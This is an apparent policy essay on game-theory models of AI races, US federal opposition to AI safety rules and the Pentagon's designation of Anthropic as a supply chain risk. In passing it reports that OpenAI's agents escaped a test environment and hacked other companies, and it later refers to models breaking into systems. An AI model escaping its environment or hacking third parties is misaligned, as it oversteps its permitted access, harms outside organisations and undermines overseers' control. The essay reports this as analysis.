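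A closer race can sometimes be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a powerful version, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The laggard does not gamble on the powerful version if enmity is moderate or if it is far behind. A capable laggard that hates its rival does gamble, and the risk of disaster then falls if it catches up. Widening the US lead could therefore increase the risk of disaster if it left China well behind but still able to win by taking risks.

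### Companies that can learn, respond and slow down

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models players who copy whatever behaviour has worked well, as firms might imitate a successful rival, instead of calculating their best move. An unsafe player develops faster but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. When the final prize is large and close, the outcome depends on the chance of this setback and on how much faster unsafe development is.

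If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, safety becomes the better choice for the group once the chance of a setback exceeds 33 per cent, but players learn to be safe only once it exceeds 78 per cent. Between those figures, all players would gain if they were all safe, but almost none choose to be, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues found that regulation would reduce welfare. But they measure welfare as the competitors' average payoff, which leaves out any harm to the public.

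When the prize is distant, everyday earnings matter more than winning, and safe players do much better. Race talk can also do harm by convincing a lab that the finish is near, which gives the lab more reason to behave as if it were in a short race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago News that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). In the model, if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can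 end up better off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one lab acting alone. In the model, three labs race through the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from speed but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. When the labs race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule best for the labs together, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and near the starting point they do not respond to a small slowdown.

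The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the model would reproduce them. The 69 months are based on labs cutting capability research to 0.06 per cent of their computing power, close to a halt. If the rule is allowed to delay the finish by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 per cent.

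The direction of Gan's results is more informative than their size. When every lab must spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the labs respond by racing harder, which cancels part of the benefit. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, will not slow the race. If labs published all their findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. Gan notes that foreign rivals would also get the findings, an effect the model leaves out.

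Most of these models have each competitor settle on a policy once. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and when the leading firm gets ahead of it both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on how this risk compares with two cutoffs:

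lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own development raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's development lowers them. Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain restraint. Above the upper cutoff, always racing at top speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

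Between the cutoffs, both racing and restraint are stable, and the firms would do better under restraint. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. They set the risk between these, at 0.9. A leader that holds back while its rival keeps racing then earns a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of less than 2 per cent is enough to make the leader race. The same leader would hold back if it expected its rival to do so after catching up. In this middle range, race rhetoric could therefore do damage by convincing each lab that the other will never slow down, even if it changed no one's enmity or profits.

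This resembles what some writers call a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident the other would too, so good information may be enough to prevent a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, so only enforceable penalties can stop it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing whether to race to superintelligence or pause, credits the trust-dilemma view to Katzke and Futerman, among others. *Against racing to AGI* also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model, arguing that a country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race.

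In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy has almost the opposite effect. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that cheats. The assumption that firms can punish cheating suits labs that have an agreement to protect, and outside evaluators who track unreleased models would help those labs. Without an agreement, learning that a rival is only slightly behind may still do harm.

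### If the assumptions are wrong

The formula d/e assumes that safety always slows a team down. But some kinds of safety win customers, as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms may have done. If these sales made up for three quarters of the speed each team lost to safety, the leader in the worked example could choose complete safety. However, customers mainly reward precautions they can see, and few would notice if a lab spent three extra months studying an unreleased model.

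Stafford and colleagues found that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can also lead states to deploy riskier versions of it, and that the added risk sometimes outweighs the safety gain.

The formula also assumes that a disaster hurts both teams equally. If it instead ruined only the winner and left the prize to its rival, the follower would have a good reason to wait, and the leader's safety would rise to (1 + d)/(1 + e), or about 0.67 in the worked example. Competition should therefore erode precautions against shared catastrophes, like loss of control over a powerful AI, more than precautions against accidents that mainly hurt one company, like an embarrassing data leak. However, Han and colleagues report that their own results hold whether the setback is personal or shared.

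Teams may also misjudge the lead. A leader that is ahead by 0.4 but believes it is ahead by only 0.2 will choose a safety level of 0.25 when its actual lead would have allowed 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the missile gap as an example of this mistake. They also cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

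A leader can also overestimate its lead. If it thinks its lead is 0.4 when it is 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the follower overtakes it by choosing a level just under 0.3. The winning AI is then slightly safer than it would have been without the mistake, but the leader loses. A government that cares most about who wins will fear overestimating its lead more than underestimating it, and so has a reason to keep exaggerating its rival's progress.

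A weakness of several later models is that they assume safety knowledge grows at the same rate however fast AI capabilities advance. Fudenberg and Koh let it rise at a fixed rate, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives two identical players the same fixed rate of safety learning. If researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by building more capable systems, a slowdown would also slow safety research, and these models overstate the benefit of slowing down.

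### Whether real labs behave this way

The best controlled evidence comes from a game experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it added to that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. After five rounds, each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

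The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. This fits the claim that competitors push each other toward unsafe choices. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, being ahead significantly reduced unsafe choices in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

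The participants were also not running companies, and a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading AI models play the same game and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did. This is little evidence of how managers at the labs that built those models would act.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, when nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. Once success looked likely, the United States funded the Manhattan Project heavily. It went ahead with the first test even though some of its scientists still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, a danger Edward Teller had raised. Their model predicts this sequence when a race becomes more decisive, but the United States had also entered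 a world war in the meantime, which would explain much of the hurry.

People inside the labs describe a situation much like the one in the models. The more than 1,200 employees who petitioned Washington in July 2026 wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this pressure can explain why companies ask for rules that would bind them, since a common rule lets each be more careful without falling behind. Companies that wanted protection from competition could make the same request, so the request alone doesn't show which motive they have. Anthropic currently promises to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead, which is close to the policy implied by the formula d/e.

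A pause at OpenAI fits the models less well. After the company's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked at least two other companies, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. A leading lab therefore stopped without an agreement, at least briefly, while its rivals could carry on. However, even under the formula d/e a leader takes some precautions, and a lab has its own reasons to stop when its systems are breaking into other companies' computers. A long pause over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone would be a harder test of the models.

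## How US officials have discouraged safety measures since 2025

Since January 2025, federal officials have mostly fought AI rules. They have opposed research much less, and apart from the Defense Department's penalty for Anthropic, they have rarely punished a lab for its own caution. But labs say they cannot be careful unless their competitors are too, so blocking common rules can reduce safety even if officials don't object to safety work itself.

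Nearly every official document on AI mentions the contest with China, so a mention is weak evidence that the China argument caused a decision. It did so only if officials would have decided differently without it. The best evidence is the timing of the decision, the other reasons officials gave, and cases in which the same argument led to a different decision.

### The race under Biden

Race framing predates Trump's second term. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

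Sullivan applied similar reasoning to AI in October 2024, when Biden issued a national security memorandum on the technology. At the National Defense University, he warned that the country could squander its lead if it did not adopt AI for national security faster. He also argued that testing could speed adoption, because people are slower to use systems whose safety they doubt.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, and the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to study and test models. Neither step let officials block a model's release. It is unclear from Sullivan's speeches whether fear of China kept the administration from going further. Both administrations wanted to beat China but disagreed about safety rules, so that aim alone cannot explain what Trump's officials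 did.

### Criticism from Vance and Sacks

Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's view at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He added that this did not mean dropping every safety concern. He mainly criticized regulation, especially European rules that he thought burdened American technology companies. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, because the rules might mainly benefit that company.

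China played a small part in Vance's speech. He warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian states, but that advice is about choosing suppliers and does not depend on how carefully American labs test their models. He could have made the same complaints about Europe and established companies if China had no AI industry.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. He was responding to an essay on AI's dangers by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and he blamed the company for state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. His reply is a good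 answer to the charge about startups in the case of SB 53, but it doesn't cover every state law.

Sacks's complaint was about startups, not China. But it covered more than regulation, because Clark's essay was mostly a warning about risk. A lab that expects such attacks may say less publicly about the dangers it finds, even if it keeps studying them.

### Withdrawal of federal support

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Labs no longer had to send the government the results of their model tests. Three days later, Trump signed an order that made it national policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance".

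Trump would very probably have revoked Biden's order even without competition from China, although the second order makes rivalry look like the motive for the first. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, saying that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

The administration kept the AI Safety Institute but changed its priorities and its name. In March 2025 Wired reported that a new agreement sent to the institute's outside research partners dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and instead prioritized reducing "ideological bias" and economic competitiveness. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that the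 institute's standards, which had always been voluntary, would no longer limit innovators.

CAISI still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also compares American models with Chinese ones, and in autumn 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. Competition with China therefore gave the government's testers more work. Complaints about censorship and bias explain the deleted words better than that competition does.

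Race framing is most prominent in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and asked agencies to find federal rules to repeal. It also asked the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden in case they unduly burdened innovation. But the plan also proposed a research programme, led by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability, methods for controlling AI systems and protecting models against attack. It assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

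This plan opposed regulation but not safety work. It called for the government to support safety research without requiring labs to act on the results. That distinction matters less once the research finds a serious flaw, because a lab that delays its product to fix the flaw could lose customers to a rival that searched less thoroughly for flaws.

### Threats and lawsuits against the states

Several states have imposed safety duties on frontier labs that federal law does not, and Republicans in Congress were the first to try to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from regulating AI. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. That November, Republicans were again promoting language to block enforcement of state AI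 laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not pass it.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Trump also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding in a federal broadband programme. He said a clutter of state rules was too risky for an industry that was driving the economy and competing with China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

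States kept passing AI safety laws despite the order's threats. New York's governor signed a frontier safety law about a week after the order. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill that went further than California's and New York's laws by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the governor signed the bill in July 2026.

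On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, which Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had challenged in court. No court had yet ruled. The 2024 act dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", in which AI contributes to unfair decisions about matters such as hiring, while the new law is based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but governors elsewhere had already vetoed or blocked broad AI bills because they considered them too hard on the industry.

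The Justice Department later backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). This appears to conflict with the White House's promise not to interfere with state laws that protect consumers and children.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to override state law. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's main objection was ideological and that the proposal singled out Colorado's law even though the state had already repealed it.

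By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, and no court had ruled on the task force's challenges or the FTC's theory. The two state laws that the Justice Department is known to have opposed in court concern discrimination and sexual images, not catastrophic risks from frontier models. In February 2026, however, the White House told Republican legislators in Utah that it opposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans, according to Axios.

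Congress could weaken state frontier safety laws more than the executive branch has so far. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws rely heavily on such requirements.

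A national law could impose duties at least as strict as those in state laws, so it would not necessarily lower safety. On November 19, Trahan called for a version that would set a federal minimum and let states keep stronger protections. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten this way before Democrats take control of the House in January.

The China argument probably made the campaign against state laws easier to defend but did not cause it. The argument failed to persuade the Senate in July 2025, and officials later relied on different complaints, such as those about ideology. Companies also had ordinary business reasons to want a single standard, though their demand for one has weakened as state laws have become more similar. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters in May 2026 that similar laws in enough big states would create a national standard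 in practice, according to Axios.

### The testing order that Trump cancelled and then signed

Trump used the China argument most directly against a safety measure on May 21, 2026, when he cancelled that day's signing of an executive order. The order would have invited developers to let the government examine powerful models before release. The White House had asked the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to attend, with one day's notice. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop the order, even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority.

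Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the AI executive order, as Görgen (2026) recounts in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*. He added that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his post, had reportedly pressed him overnight to drop the order. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Sacks is said to have called it "just something doomers wanted".

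Some of this is disputed. Musk denied any involvement and said he did not know what was in the order, according to Doocs' *Trump Abruptly Halts AI Safety Executive Order* (2026), an online summary of press reports. The summary also cites a New York Times report that Trump cancelled after learning that some chief executives could not attend.

Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is the official text, sets up the following process:

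1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

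The third step is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and Doocs reports that the labs had wanted 14.

The China argument cannot explain the whole episode, because Trump signed on June 2 but not on May 21, and the American lead was much the same on both dates. Lobbying probably mattered more to the timing, if press accounts of it are right. The China argument could explain why the review became shorter, but the companies had their own reason to want a short review, since delays cost them sales whether or not China catches up. The argument also gave Trump a public reason for a decision that suited several companies.

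A 90-day review would also have hurt the US lead over China less than Trump implied. A lab could have kept training its next model during the review, or declined the review. The longer window would mainly have delayed the release of finished models, which matters more for sales than for staying ahead in research.

Analysts assessed the signed order differently. The Center for Strategic and International Studies commentary *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* found little appetite to regulate the industry. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, described the order as the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. These judgments are compatible because the administration had previously done so little to oversee AI.

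The order may matter more for what a later government could build on it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026) argues that the order rejects licensing while setting up the framework for it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the same possibility as a danger. Lennett reports that Thierer argued such open-ended orders can give officials control over much more than security, and that he called the idea that they are voluntary a fiction.

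### When the government held back models itself

The administration has been more willing to restrict particular models than to write general rules. On April 30, 2026, it blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations a powerful model to find and fix software flaws. Jones Walker treats this as part of a pattern of hostility to safety efforts. But the decision also limited how many organisations could use a model with strong hacking abilities, so it could just as well count as caution.

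Officials imposed clearer restrictions that summer, using export controls, which limit foreign access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After they found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and split the release into restricted tiers, as Nolan reported.

US officials do sometimes delay AI models despite the race with China, and these cases are the strongest examples. Trump complained that a voluntary review might get in the way of the American lead, and within weeks his administration took two leading American models off the market. Rivalry with China may even have encouraged the restrictions, because a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous in an adversary's hands. The rivalry can therefore lead officials both to hurry a model's development and to restrict its release.

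However, the restrictions were narrower than a general slowdown in AI development. They responded to cybersecurity risks, not to the risk of people losing control of an AI system, and they limited access to finished models but not the training of new ones. Officials also published few rules, so a lab could not easily know beforehand what would satisfy them. That uncertainty could discourage openness, because a company that expects a warning to lead to a ban has a reason not to give one. Anthropic had itself warned officials about Mythos's cyber risks, according to Doocs.

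The voluntary review process also remained opaque. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework for evaluating new models but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

### The White House accord

The administration was under pressure to do more by September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems and several lab leaders had called for a slowdown. On September 29, Trump and the companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend). It also promised to give its safety staff enough authority to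 keep models from hacking other systems, to hire an independent auditor and to have a committee of its board review the results.

These promises cover the labs' own conduct and go beyond cybersecurity. The government's sponsorship of them suggests that it does not oppose all safety work. The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

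But the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and the companies were already taking some of the promised steps. Trump expected the labs to be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He still opposed federal legislation, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of such legislation.

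That week's events gave reasons both to trust self-policing and to doubt it. The day before the signing, OpenAI had stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Sam Altman said that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model. But on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. An outside auditor with access to the company's records might have caught that problem, provided it could publish its findings or force a response. Under the accord's published terms, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

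Trump cited the race with China several times that day. He said it would have no "second place", and promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI because the United States was "leading by a lot". He had been reluctant even to cooperate with Beijing on safety, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had drawn the opposite conclusion in May, when he said that the US lead made a safety protocol with China possible.

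The argument about competition with China probably did more to limit the accord than to produce it. Trump wanted an agreement because of the hacking incidents and public alarm. His belief that America must not slow down is one reason the agreement includes audits but no limit on the speed of AI development, though his dislike of regulation and the companies' preference for voluntary terms could have led to the same result.

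The administration has since put more effort into punishing misuse. In November 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Without slowing the labs, prosecutors can deter people from using AI to commit crimes. They can do much less about an accident during training, when the harm may come before there is anyone to charge.

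## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, cut off Anthropic after the company refused to lift two limits on how the military could use Claude. The case is the clearest example of what the government can do to a lab that keeps such limits. The lawsuits that followed made the department's memos and emails public.

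### The contract and the ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists these facts as undisputed. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both bans were only written terms, since Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use.

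In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. In his memo, he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

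Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and every other agency from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

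That act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business. President Biden used it in 2023 to make labs report their safety tests. Hegseth threatened to use it to remove a lab's limits but did not do so, and the courts never had to decide whether the act lets the government dictate a product's terms of use or make a lab retrain its model. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger to national security.

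Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase them out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

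OpenAI announced its own deal within hours and said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Axios reported that OpenAI's critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Amodei called the deal's protections "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. He was judging a competitor that had just taken his company's place, and a fair comparison would need the full text of both contracts.

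Negotiations with Anthropic continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What a supply chain risk label does

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress wrote the older one, section 3252 of the military code, in 2010, when it feared that enemies could use the global technology industry to slip malicious code or faulty parts into military computers. The law allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. In its 2012 instructions, the department described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

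The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account of the litigation on the blog Bot Mutiny. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) says the government had never before applied such a designation to an American company.

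Trump and Hegseth went well beyond what section 3252 allows. The section does not let the secretary bar a supplier from other agencies or stop defense contractors from dealing with that supplier on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

The $200 million agreement was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

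The estimates of lost revenue are Anthropic's own, and the government replied that the company's revenue and valuation had kept growing. Lin gave that reply little weight because the growth the government cited came after she suspended the measures on March 26.

### Who decides how the military uses AI

The department's main argument was about who has authority over the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people would decide the armed forces' future, "not unelected tech executives". Michael raised a practical objection, saying in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans.

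Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The question made Michael worry that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the ban that he had no objection to that use.

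The department's allies think the courts should have given such doubts more weight. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) wrote that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He defended the bans as a judgement about his product. Anthropic's testing had convinced him that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and mistakes there could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

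The Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about who would decide on these uses if the department's plans changed. A promise to obey the law does not prevent uses that the law permits, and Anthropic believed that gaps in surveillance law left some such uses legal. But voters cannot remove a chief executive who sets the wrong limits.

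The department has a strong case for choosing suppliers that accept its terms, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. But that does not explain why it needed the designation when Anthropic had offered to leave. The best argument for the department is that contractors also used Claude in products they sold to it, so cancelling its own agreement would not have removed the model. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that the department had not raised this problem in the memo justifying the designation.

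### Two courts and two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation on March 26 | Refused to suspend it on April 8 |
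| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Position in November 2026 | Set aside | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had worked under both bans for two years without calling them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute, and he and Trump acted the day after Amodei's public refusal.

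Lin also thought that the department did not believe its own warnings. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The government stopped making this claim after the company showed that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. Meanwhile, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The department had also broken its own rules by taking the risk assessment from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence.

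The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September decision, held that the 2018 act requires no bad motive. He wrote that its definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the point about installed models, he reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. Anthropic had received no warning before the exclusion, but the majority considered any error harmless because the company later put its case to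 Hegseth, who rejected it in June.

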